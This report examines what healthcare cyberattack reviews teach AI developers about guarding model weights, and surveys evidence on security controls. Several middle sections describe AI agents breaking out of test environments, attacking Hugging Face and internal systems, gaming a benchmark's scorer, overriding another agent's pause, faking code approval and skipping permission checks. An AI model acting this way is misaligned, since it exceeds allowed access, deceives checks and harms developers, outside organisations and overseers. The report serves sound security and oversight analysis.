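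What appears to be the same incident became public almost at once. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, quoted a spokesperson confirming that Anthropic was investigating reported access through a supplier. Breached.Company's blog post *Mythos Inside* links the incident to Mercor, which recruits experts to help train models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed on 31 March 2026 that it was one of thousands of organisations affected by tampering with popular open-source software, and a gang claimed to have taken about four terabytes of its data. The link to Anthropic is unconfirmed, and Anthropic blames a flaw in a data collection platform. Still, three competing developers shared this supplier, as many American pharmacies and doctors shared Change Healthcare.

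In November 2025, OpenAI also disclosed a breach at a supplier. Intruders at Mixpanel, an analytics company it used, had copied the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's business customers. OpenAI's own systems were not involved, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

In October 2026 researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to the trade publication eSecurity Planet. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

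Cathedral sells security and Anthropic has a reputation to protect, so neither is neutral. Both say the agents got in through a supplier's software, the same kind of weakness that has exposed health organisations. No public evidence shows that the researchers tried to cross from Anthropic's business systems to its weights, so the incident is not evidence that the separation between them held.

### Old settings and unclear ownership

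Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an accident on a cluster of linked computers that held very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task there. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs, the programs people run on the cluster.

The company did not log this employee's use of AI, and its automated monitoring did not cover the agents. Anthropic found out only because of the damage. It believes the agent made a mistake while trying to delete its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. If the agent had copied files instead, there would have been much less to notice. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or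 all use of sensitive clusters.

OpenAI's agents also exploited neglected parts of its network. On 26 June they gained administrator rights through a flaw in an outdated feature of the package store. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the store. On 19 July they broke out of one environment through a publicly known flaw that OpenAI had not yet fixed on that machine. English and Irish hospitals also had unpatched computers, but this flaw was recent, so OpenAI may have had little time to fix it.

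The same day, a different model found key material that agents had left behind after an earlier break-in and used it to make itself an administrator. OpenAI had not replaced the key, presumably because nobody there knew the agents had taken it. An undetected intrusion can therefore make the next one easier.

OpenAI's planned reforms suggest what was missing. The company intends to specify which teams must respond when a model misbehaves, and who may pause the work, isolate systems or approve a restart. It says such behaviour does not always fit its categories of safety or security incidents. That helps explain how a research team, the on-call staff and the incident's leaders could each know only part of what had happened. SingHealth, by contrast, had named the people who should decide, but they misunderstood their duties.

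Anthropic had started cleaning up its systems in April 2026, three months before these disclosures. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, retired old configurations, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. The last change implies that at least some clusters had been less strict before. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and the July incidents happened there.

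### Employees as insiders

The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee took place at Google. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files concerned the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models, not the models' weights. According to the indictment, Google discovered the copying in late December 2023, after learning that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

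Google took about 19 months to notice Ding's copying, and it investigated because of a clue from outside its network. Ding had legitimate access to the information he copied, so stronger passwords or MFA would not have stopped him. The case helps fill the health reviews' gap on insiders.

Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The allegation remains unproven, and the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to the technology site TechSpot. How long the device had been there and who found it are not public. If the accusation is true, the engineer was most likely trying to record conversations, which limits on outgoing data do not protect.

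### AI agents as insiders

Like a dishonest employee, OpenAI's agents started inside the company with working credentials and an assigned task. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' records and learn why they had attacked Hugging Face. Two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who has also criticised Anthropic's security promises.

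Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later took part in the attack. A few of them acted as coordinators and assigned work to others.

Impossible tasks were an important cause. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring system to reject answers obtained this way, so they looked for a way to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to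 steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved any score.

Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, and they were not looking for anything valuable, but they exploited previously unknown flaws and kept going for days. Nothing suggests that they looked for weights. A model whose task involved weights might behave the same way, though no public case shows this.

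The incident also casts doubt on relying on another agent for second-party approval. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, according to OpenAI.

#### What happened inside OpenAI's network

The attack on OpenAI's own systems is more relevant to weights. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also gained administrator control of a research cluster, as OpenAI's timeline shows. Shepparton News' *OpenAI's network was hacked by its own rogue AI agents* reports two incidents that day.

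Five and a half hours is a quick response compared with the health cases, but it is long enough to copy the compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products, but does not say in its technical report whether the agents could have reached any model's weights. After the incident, OpenAI moved the weights of the research model and related models to restricted storage and began to replace their encryption keys. It also promised to control access to weights more tightly in general. These steps would make sense whether or not the weights had been exposed.

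The METR investigation could not settle this, because OpenAI had left the events of 19 July out of its scope. The permitted period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the scope as covering only the last week of that period. The investigation also missed the sightings in May, which came before the permitted period.

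The investigation had other limits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, though the investigators say this cut nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They could not run the research model that had done most of the damage. Because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI models to read them, and they describe those models as often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

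Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they say this affected some of their wording. LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to its narrow scope, and one pointed out that METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. These are serious restrictions, but a client also set the terms of PwC's review of the HSE, and that review still uncovered a great deal. The METR findings are probably reliable on how the agents cooperated, but they provide no evidence of how well OpenAI protects its weights.

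#### Similar behaviour elsewhere

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had the same problem in late July 2026. It had deliberately given models internet access for a hacking exercise, and in ten of 122 runs they acted against real targets, ai.rud.is reports. In the worst case, a model tried to slip malicious code into someone else's software and used a second account to fake approval for the change. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, nine days after the tests began.

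Anthropic now takes a more serious view of its own incidents than it first did. In July it described the three it had found by then as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that the internet was simulated. After closer study, it concluded that the models had also tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless. It stresses that each model worked alone, pursued only its assigned exercise and did not hide what it did. Singapore's first official account of the SingHealth breach was likewise less critical of the authorities than the later inquiry.

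### Weights that did leak

In two well-documented cases, developers lost control of model weights without a break-in at the developer. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a copy online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model that closely resembled one of Mistral's appeared online. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee at one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

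In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders it trusted, so better security on its own network would not have helped. For the same reason, neither model was closed in the way OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models are.

### How the incidents came to light

The table compares the main incidents by how the company found out. "Not public" means that no detail has appeared.

| Incident | How it came to light | Time before discovery | What the company says was not taken or affected |
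|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Its own monitoring, after earlier warnings | About eight weeks from the first sighting | Customer data |
| Filters off at Anthropic, 2025–26 | Not public | Eleven months | Not a theft; no clear misuse found |
| Anthropic's test runs online, 2026 | A review after OpenAI's disclosure, then a second search | About three to seven months | Its own networks played no part |
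| Contractors' access key, 2026 | An outside tip | Several weeks | Weights, customer data, core networks |
| Deleted jobs at Anthropic | The damage itself | Not public | Not a theft |
| Cathedral's entry to Anthropic, 2026 | Not public | Not public; entry took under 12 hours | Weights, source code, conversations |
| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | News of his start-up | About 19 months | Weights were not among the stolen secrets |

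A company's own security alerts are known to have exposed only one of these incidents, the attack by OpenAI's agents, and it took more than one alert. A tip, another company's announcement or visible damage exposed three of the others. A quiet theft of weights might produce none of these.

Nearly all of these incidents come from two companies, but that doesn't mean the other developers are safer, because a company that looks for faults and reports them will have a worse record than one that does neither. METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Axios notes that Meta has said its models also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic published its filter failure voluntarily, partly to prompt other developers to look for the same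 gap, and The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable.

Disclosure has also brought companies legal trouble and political criticism. Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI after the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Casar used Anthropic's admissions to criticise that company. Both companies still withhold some information. Anthropic withheld one incident entirely from its August report, although a Claude model it had asked to check the draft judged the incident among the most informative about the models' behaviour. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI staff forum in early 2023, and that the company had told its employees and board but not the public.

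Casar had also asked Anthropic which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach, and how often in the past year a model inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment. On 2 September 2026 he wrote that the company had answered neither question. The answers would be better evidence of how safe the weights are than any incident disclosed so far.

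## How far can findings about hospitals be applied to AI developers?

Some findings from the hospital reviews apply well to AI developers, especially those on handling warnings, deciding who is responsible and controlling suppliers. Findings about recovery apply poorly, and the health cases offer almost no evidence about bribed employees or misbehaving AI models. The reviews also have weaknesses as evidence, even about hospitals.

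### What a review can prove

A post-incident review covers an organisation that failed and rarely looks at similar ones that did not. This makes it hard to tell which weaknesses mattered. PwC expects many other organisations to have some of the HSE's faults, and most of them have presumably never suffered an attack on that scale.

Published reviews also cover an unusual group of victims, mostly public health services. Private companies, at least in the United States, have legal reasons to write little down. For *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods, Böhme and colleagues interviewed 69 people who deal with cyberattacks, including 28 lawyers and 20 technical investigators. Most of the lawyers discouraged investigators from producing a formal report or putting recommended fixes in writing, and some edited reports to obscure the root cause. The lawyers worried that people suing the victim could demand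 the documents and use a finding, such as a missed software update, against it.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, describe a related tactic in which a lawyer hires the technical investigators on the victim's behalf, so that the rules protecting legal advice may also cover their findings. This may help explain why UnitedHealth has published nothing like PwC's review. It also means organisations with tight budgets are probably overrepresented in the public record. The leading AI developers are American companies with the same reasons to stay silent, although OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed more than one would expect given those reasons.

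A victim that commissions its own review can also influence what the reviewers examine. PwC's remit at the HSE, for example, excluded whether IT spending was adequate, and PwC looked back no more than five years. PwC assessed the HSE's defences using its own list of controls for stopping ransomware gangs, and limited its technical analysis to the methods these attackers had used. Ebert et al. (2023), in *Learning from safety science*, warn that in such investigations "what you look for is what you find". An investigator who searches for a technical cause will tend to recommend a technical fix, while one who studies workplace culture may blame the culture for the same incident. PwC did examine management as well as technology, but the 25 serious gaps it found were in protection against ransomware, so they don't show whether a spy could have bribed an administrator.

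Reviews seldom show that a missing control would have stopped the attack. The criminals entered Change Healthcare through a portal without MFA, but nobody knows whether they would have given up if the portal had required it. Comparisons across many organisations are a better way to measure a control's effect. PwC's claim about the HSE's slow response has more support than most such claims, because Hospital A and Ireland's Department of Health provide a comparison.

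Reviewers are much better placed to explain how people behaved. PwC held 81 interviews, 53 of them one-to-one with staff at the HSE's national centre, and could read internal emails. An outside scan of a network could have found an unpatched server, but only this kind of access could show that HSE staff had misread Hospital A's warning, or that a manager at SingHealth's contractor had held back a report.

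### Knowing how the story ends

Reviewers know that the attack succeeded, which can make the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the first experiment to demonstrate it directly.

Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a short passage about an unfamiliar event and four possible outcomes. One passage described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. The others first read that one of the four outcomes had occurred, which was false for most of them. On average, the first group gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, while students who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent.

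Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. Naming an outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by an average of 11 percentage points, and roughly doubled the odds that students gave it. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to the detail that British officers had learned caution after sharp defeats. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still overestimated how much they would have known, so asking reviewers to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough.

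FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists three later attempts to repeat the work. A 2021 study of 890 people found a moderate effect, but the other two, from 2024 and 2025, did not find a reliable one. The bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Fischhoff writes in *Judgment and Decision Making* that the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's book on the attack on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his research. She showed how people later blamed the American naval commander for missing signals buried in noise. The reviewers in Ireland faced a similar problem. Cobalt Strike on an office computer looks like an obvious warning now, but to judge the staff who missed it fairly, the reviewers would need to know how many other alerts the staff saw that week and how many were harmless. The HSE's alert server is gone, so nobody can fully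 count those alerts.

The first of two good replies is that knowing the outcome can teach people something real. Fischhoff accepts that if the same kind of event keeps happening, an observer should learn from each result. Ransomware attacks do recur, and Cobalt Strike has come before encryption so often that investigators have good reason to treat it as a danger sign.

Hindsight bias does little to weaken the finding that the alerts deserved a proper investigation, because some people recognised the danger at the time. Hospital A and Ireland's Department of Health called in specialists before anyone knew how the attack would end, and administrators in Singapore noticed the suspicious logins weeks before the theft. Hindsight bias is a bigger problem for PwC's criticism of what the HSE's managers told the board, because no comparable organisation's board heard the same facts and acted on them.

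### Copying air-crash investigators

Critics of the present system often point to aviation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, and its public reports have led to changes in regulations, company policies and manufacturing standards, according to The Conversation's *How airplane crash investigations can improve cybersecurity*. The National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, cited the NTSB in a 1991 report that called for collecting data on computer security incidents.

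In *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, Knake, Shostack and Wheeler (2021) drew on a workshop of more than 70 experts to work out what a similar board for cyberattacks would need. They concluded that investigations by the victim, or by a firm it hires, cannot replace independent ones, because companies choose what to reveal. A board would probably need legal power to demand evidence. It should keep fact-finding separate from assigning blame, so that victims can speak openly, and publish as much as it safely can even though attackers will read its reports.

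By these standards, Singapore's inquiry is the best of the health reviews, because the government rather than SingHealth appointed the committee. PwC's review is less independent. METR's investigation at OpenAI is also less independent, because OpenAI controlled its scope.

An independent board would still have to find out that an incident had happened. Knake and colleagues point out that most cyber incidents leave no equivalent of a crash site. They also warn that the usual search for a "root cause" encourages investigators to treat an incident as isolated when it may reflect a wider fault. Incomplete MFA, for instance, looks like a local oversight until several health cases are compared and a pattern appears.

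Their proposal to collect reports of near misses, attacks that at least one control stopped, would help add successful defenders to a record that lacks them. After a near miss, the victim has less to hide, and investigators can see which control worked. Ireland's Department of Health had a near miss, but it was outside the scope of PwC's review.

### Rich companies and poor hospitals

The most obvious difference between the two sectors is money. More than a third of the HSE's servers had passed the end of their maker's normal support, whereas Anthropic can afford to replace any computer it owns. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported that the company was nearing a valuation of $1 trillion in mid-2026, and the Associated Press put it at about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November.

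UnitedHealth's wealth did not protect it, and PwC's interviews with HSE staff suggest why money might not protect an AI developer either. Many staff were frustrated that the organisation paid for new projects and features instead of maintaining the underlying systems. A company racing to release its next model has at least as much reason to put new features ahead of maintenance.

Fast growth can also produce neglected systems within months. Anthropic expects to add computing sites whose security is uneven, and outdated instructions on one of its clusters let AI agents skip permission checks. Developers therefore have little use for advice to replace old Windows computers, but they can benefit as much as hospitals from keeping a complete list of systems, with someone responsible for each.

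### Thefts that nobody notices

Weight thieves stay hidden, which affects the evidence as well as the danger, because nobody reviews an attack that goes unnoticed. Reviews of healthcare cyberattacks are therefore mostly about intruders who meant to reveal themselves eventually.

Even so, a ransomware gang has to avoid being caught until it is ready to encrypt, and the alerts that the HSE missed came during that period. The SingHealth attacker, who was after information, also left signs that staff saw. Such early signs matter more to an AI developer, because no ransom note will later reveal an intrusion that staff missed. They may also be harder to spot than those at the HSE, where the attackers hardly tried to hide.

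### Losses that nobody can reverse

The HSE took 130 days to restore nearly all its applications. The Comptroller and Auditor General compared this with an average of 70 days in other breaches. Restoring systems would not give a developer back control of leaked weights. Two of PwC's eight general lessons for other organisations, on crisis plans and disaster recovery, are written for a victim that has lost the use of all its computers. A weight thief would have no reason to cause such a loss.

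Hospitals have permanent losses too, because they cannot make stolen patient records secret again. On 20 May 2021, the HSE obtained a High Court order that banned anyone from sharing or publishing its data. A developer could seek a similar order for leaked weights. Such an order can deter newspapers and websites but would do little to stop criminals or a foreign government.

The health cases therefore suggest that a developer has to prevent the copying of its model weights or stop it while it is happening. Backups still protect against an intruder or AI agent that deletes files.

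### Governments as attackers

Hospitals mostly face criminals, but AI developers also have to worry about foreign intelligence services. Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections describes the aim as guarding the weights against "non-state threat actors". A disputed policy change in May 2025 expanded the group of attackers the standard doesn't cover from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and anyone working under a state's influence, according to Anthropic.

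Defenders of the comparison can reply that spies use cheap methods when they work, as the SingHealth attacker did. Blocking those methods forces a state to spend more and stops most criminals.

That reply supports fixing the basics, but not relying on them alone. None of the five health cases includes a defender who kept out a determined state attacker, so they can't show how much more protection a developer would need.

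### Software that works like staff

AI developers give AI agents wide access to their own systems, and no hospital in the reviews had anything similar. Anthropic said in August 2026 that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, which the company called an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to O'Brien's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026).

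The nearest parallel in the health cases is a privileged account with more access than its owner needs. A developer can apply a similar remedy by limiting each agent to the systems its task requires. But agents far outnumber administrators, and people cannot read everything they do. According to ai.rud.is, automated monitors at Anthropic check all of one category of internal traffic and as little as 0.02 percent of another, and pass about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. The company admits there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

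In one respect, investigators can learn more from agents than PwC could from hospital staff, because agents often leave a full written record of their reasoning from the time, while people have to reconstruct theirs months later. This helps only if the company keeps the record, and Anthropic had none for the agent that deleted other people's jobs.

### Which lessons carry over

Of the findings about hospitals, the case for acting on alerts applies best to AI developers. It rests on the judgement of people who recognised the danger without knowing the outcome, and OpenAI has since failed to act on alerts too. An AI developer also has less excuse for waiting. The HSE could not cut off its network without disrupting hospitals, whereas OpenAI could have stopped a hacking test in June 2026 and accepted some delay.

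The lesson about giving people clear responsibility for security also applies strongly to AI developers, provided that responsibility includes the authority to stop work. SingHealth and OpenAI both had people assigned to respond, and a security chief alone would not have been enough in either case.

Findings about suppliers may apply more strongly to AI developers than to hospitals. Developers rely on outside companies for computing, testing and data labelling, and a large developer has more power than a hospital to insist on checking a supplier's logins.

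Lessons about backups and ransom payments apply only weakly to AI developers, because they are mostly about restoring systems. A developer that paid a thief to keep stolen weights private would be no safer than UnitedHealth was after its payment.

The evidence from healthcare cyberattacks includes almost nothing on recruited employees, wiretaps, physical break-ins or secret changes to a model, and nothing on an AI model copying itself out of the company. Developers need other evidence on these threats, such as espionage prosecutions like the one against Linwei Ding. They can also produce some through testing. PwC advises every organisation to have ethical hackers simulate a complete attack, and a developer could ask them to try to reach the weights with an employee's or an AI agent's access.

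## Which security controls have been measured, and how well do they work?

To measure a control, researchers have to compare people or organisations that had it with others that did not. They have done this for phishing training, MFA, patching and EDR, among others. Of these four, only phishing training has been tested in large randomised trials, which found that it achieved very little. Most of the evidence on the other three is correlational, and much of it comes from companies that sell security products or insurance.

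### Phishing training

The American health department recommends that medium-sized and large health organisations train their staff every year and send them simulated phishing emails every month. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied both practices at UC San Diego Health, a hospital group in California. Over eight months in 2023, the hospital sent fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees, randomly divided into five groups. Employees who clicked on the link saw a training page in four of the groups and only an error message in the fifth.

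Trained employees had 9.5 percent lower odds of clicking than untrained ones, an average difference of 1.7 percentage points. The content of the email mattered far more. A message about resetting an Outlook password got clicks from 1.8 percent of recipients, while one about vacation policy got clicks from 30.8 percent. Trained staff did hardly any better than untrained staff on the vacation email. By the eighth month, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once.

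More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later, but this may only be because careful people are more likely to finish exercises. Employees who had just taken the annual course clicked about as often as those whose training was more than a year out of date. The hospital could not randomise the annual course because every employee had to take it.

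The trial covered one hospital group and counted clicks, not break-ins. The error message may also have made some untrained employees suspicious, which would hide part of the training's benefit. Ho and colleagues did not examine whether training leads staff to report suspicious emails faster, which could help defenders even if just as many people click.

Trials at other organisations had similar results, though. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed about 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months and showed a random half of them a training page when they clicked on a fake phishing email. In the trained half, 801 people clicked on two or more fake emails, compared with 647 in the other half. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit. But according to Ho and colleagues, employees who only received emails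 warning of consequences for future clicks did just as well, so the benefit may come mainly from the reminder.

The San Diego hospital group receives about 30 million emails a month and its filter blocks half of them, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), a trade magazine article. Even if filtering were 99.9 percent successful, roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails could still get through. As a rough estimate, if one recipient in ten clicked, there would be 1,500 clicks a month, and a drop of 1.7 points would prevent about 250 of them.

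### Multi-factor authentication

Ho and colleagues suggest that technical defences, such as MFA with hardware keys, may be a better use of limited money. The best-known figures on MFA come from Microsoft, which sells it. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) estimated that between April and September 2022 attackers took over 1.0071 percent of business accounts without MFA and 0.0079 percent of those with it, a reduction of 99.2 percent. Specialists checked a sample of accounts with suspicious activity by hand, and the researchers scaled the results up to all accounts with a method epidemiologists use to count under-reported cases.

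MFA may not fully explain this result, because organisations that use it may also have better passwords or attract fewer attacks. The specialists could also have missed takeovers that looked like ordinary use. A second test in the same paper largely avoids the first problem, because it covered only attacks in which the attacker already had the right password. It examined 7,861 accounts with MFA whose leaked passwords attackers had tried to use. MFA stopped 98.6 percent of these attempts. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66 percent of cases, and Microsoft's authentication app in about 1 percent.

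MFA seems to work less well against attackers who target a particular person. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, in which extra login checks stopped every automated attack and 96 percent of bulk phishing, but only 76 percent of targeted attacks.

#### What a 99 percent reduction leaves

The value of a relative reduction in risk depends on the base rate, which is the risk without the control. The table shows this for a company with 1,000 accounts, assuming an intruder needs to compromise only one. It uses Microsoft's five-month compromise rates, then repeats the calculation with rates ten times as high, both with and without MFA.

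| MFA coverage | Accounts lost, on average | Chance of losing at least one | Accounts lost at ten times the risk | Chance of losing at least one at ten times the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Almost 100% | 101 | Almost 100% |
| 950 of 1,000 accounts | 0.6 | 44% | 5.8 | Over 99% |
| All accounts | 0.08 | 8% | 0.8 | 55% |

In both cases MFA cuts the risk to each covered account by 99.2 percent. With full coverage, the company is unlikely to lose an account at Microsoft's base rate, but more likely than not to lose one at ten times that rate. In the middle row, where coverage is incomplete, almost nine-tenths of the expected losses come from the 50 accounts without MFA.

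The calculation unrealistically assumes that every account is equally exposed and independent of the others, and a stolen account is only the start of a break-in. But the calculation helps explain why MFA looks much more effective in studies of accounts than in studies of whole companies.

### What insurance claims show

Insurers and brokers know which of their clients have suffered attacks, and they ask about security before selling a policy. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, matched clients' questionnaire answers with incidents reported between November 2020 and November 2021. For each control, the company divided the incident rate among clients without it by the rate among clients with it, so a ratio of 2 means that clients without the control reported incidents twice as often.

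Marsh McLennan is an interested party, because it earns money from cyber insurance and security advice. The table gives some of its results.

| What clients said they did | Ratio | Share of clients doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Used tools that enforce secure settings on all systems (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managed administrator rights on individual computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Used advanced endpoint security, an early form of EDR | 2.23 | 82% |
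| Aimed to patch high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Ran phishing tests at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Aimed to patch critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |
| Required MFA for remote logins, administrators and sensitive data | 1.44 | Not given |

These ratios are poor guides to what each control achieves, because Marsh McLennan tested each control alone and companies that adopt one tend to adopt others. The figure for hardening compares the 96 percent of clients that had it with the 4 percent that did not, and a company without such a common control probably neglects much else. Patching critical flaws quickly should matter more than patching high-severity ones, which are less dangerous, but the ratio for high-severity flaws is larger. This is likely because the few companies that aimed to fix even the less urgent flaws within a week were the most diligent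 in general.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) describes an industry study of ransomware victims in which 69 percent of those with multi-factor authentication (MFA) paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of those without it. MFA does not restore encrypted files, so the victims that had it were probably better prepared in other ways.

Phishing tests provide the best check on the insurance figures because they have been studied in randomised trials. Marsh McLennan's ratio is higher for phishing tests than for MFA, and its update, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), ranked training and phishing tests fourth among all the controls. The trials, however, found almost no benefit. Faster reporting, which the San Diego trial did not measure, could explain some of the gap, but most of it probably reflects the kind of company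 that runs such tests.

#### Clients and questionnaires

Insurers also have data only on their own clients. Only about 10 percent of small and medium-sized companies worldwide have cyber insurance, according to *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report from an insurance industry body. Companies that lacked the standard controls risked being refused cover. Those that got it anyway may have been unusually safe in other ways, which would make the missing controls look less useful than they are.

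Questionnaires also don't record what a company actually does. Marsh McLennan asked clients how quickly they aimed to install patches, not how long they took. About half aimed to fix critical flaws within seven days. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) cites a Verizon report in which 60 to 70 percent of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited were still open after seven days, whatever the organisation's security maturity. The two figures cover different companies and years, but the gap is large. Pain and Romanosky add that insurers can see little of their clients' internal security, and that some clients withhold information because they worry about the price of future cover.

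MFA is especially hard to judge from a form, as the unprotected portal at Change Healthcare showed. NetDiligence's *Ransomware Advisory Board* (2026), which collects the observations of forensic investigators and law enforcement, warns that attackers routinely get around weak versions, such as those that still allow text-message codes or old login methods. Adoption is now close to 90 to 100 percent, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk*, so having MFA hardly distinguishes one company from another. Marsh's 2025 update compared types of MFA and found that companies using phishing-resistant MFA were 9 percent less likely to suffer a breach than those using other kinds.

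### The Cyber Essentials scheme

Some of the largest effects claimed for security controls come from Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme for organisations that adopt a basic set of technical controls. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK's cybersecurity minister said that certified organisations were 92 percent less likely to make an insurance claim. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which a consultancy carried out for Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, cites an earlier figure of 80 percent fewer claims among certified organisations than among uncertified ones with the same insurance policy.

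Using the same policy makes the comparison fairer, but the main difficulty is still that certified organisations are a small, self-selected group. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 of the more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024. Certified organisations told the evaluators they would very likely have adopted the controls without the scheme. If they are right, the scheme caused little of the difference in claims, although the controls may still have caused some of it.

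The evaluation mostly measured opinions. The consultancy surveyed 606 organisations that held or had once held a certificate and 516 that never had. Of the first group, 82 percent were confident that the controls protected them against common attacks. But those that had never held a certificate were about as confident in their own understanding of security, which the evaluators took as a sign of overconfidence. About a third of certified organisations first joined mainly because government contracts required it. These organisations would make a better test of the scheme because they did not join out of a special interest in security.

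DSIT also cites a 2015 study in which the controls dealt with 99 percent of flaws that attackers could reach over the internet. Woods and Seymour examine a later paper that tested the controls on four invented companies and found a similar result. Its researchers picked 200 known flaws at random, but real attackers don't choose flaws that way. The researchers also assumed that the companies installed patches on time, which real companies often fail to do.

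*Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) followed 15 organisations over time as they changed their controls, which avoids comparing different kinds of company. The improvement was only 4 to 9 percent at four financial organisations, probably because regulation had already pushed them to monitor closely and restrict access. The sample is small, and anything else that changed over the same period could have affected the results.

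### Hardening, patching, EDR and segmentation

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 of them from industry, that linked security measures to real incidents. Reducing the attack surface, the number of ways in that an outsider can find, was consistently the best predictor of fewer incidents. Hardening systems and closing unused network connections both reduce it. Patching speed was the second-best predictor. In one insurer's data, companies with a single unfixed critical flaw were 33 percent more likely to make a claim, and companies running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely.

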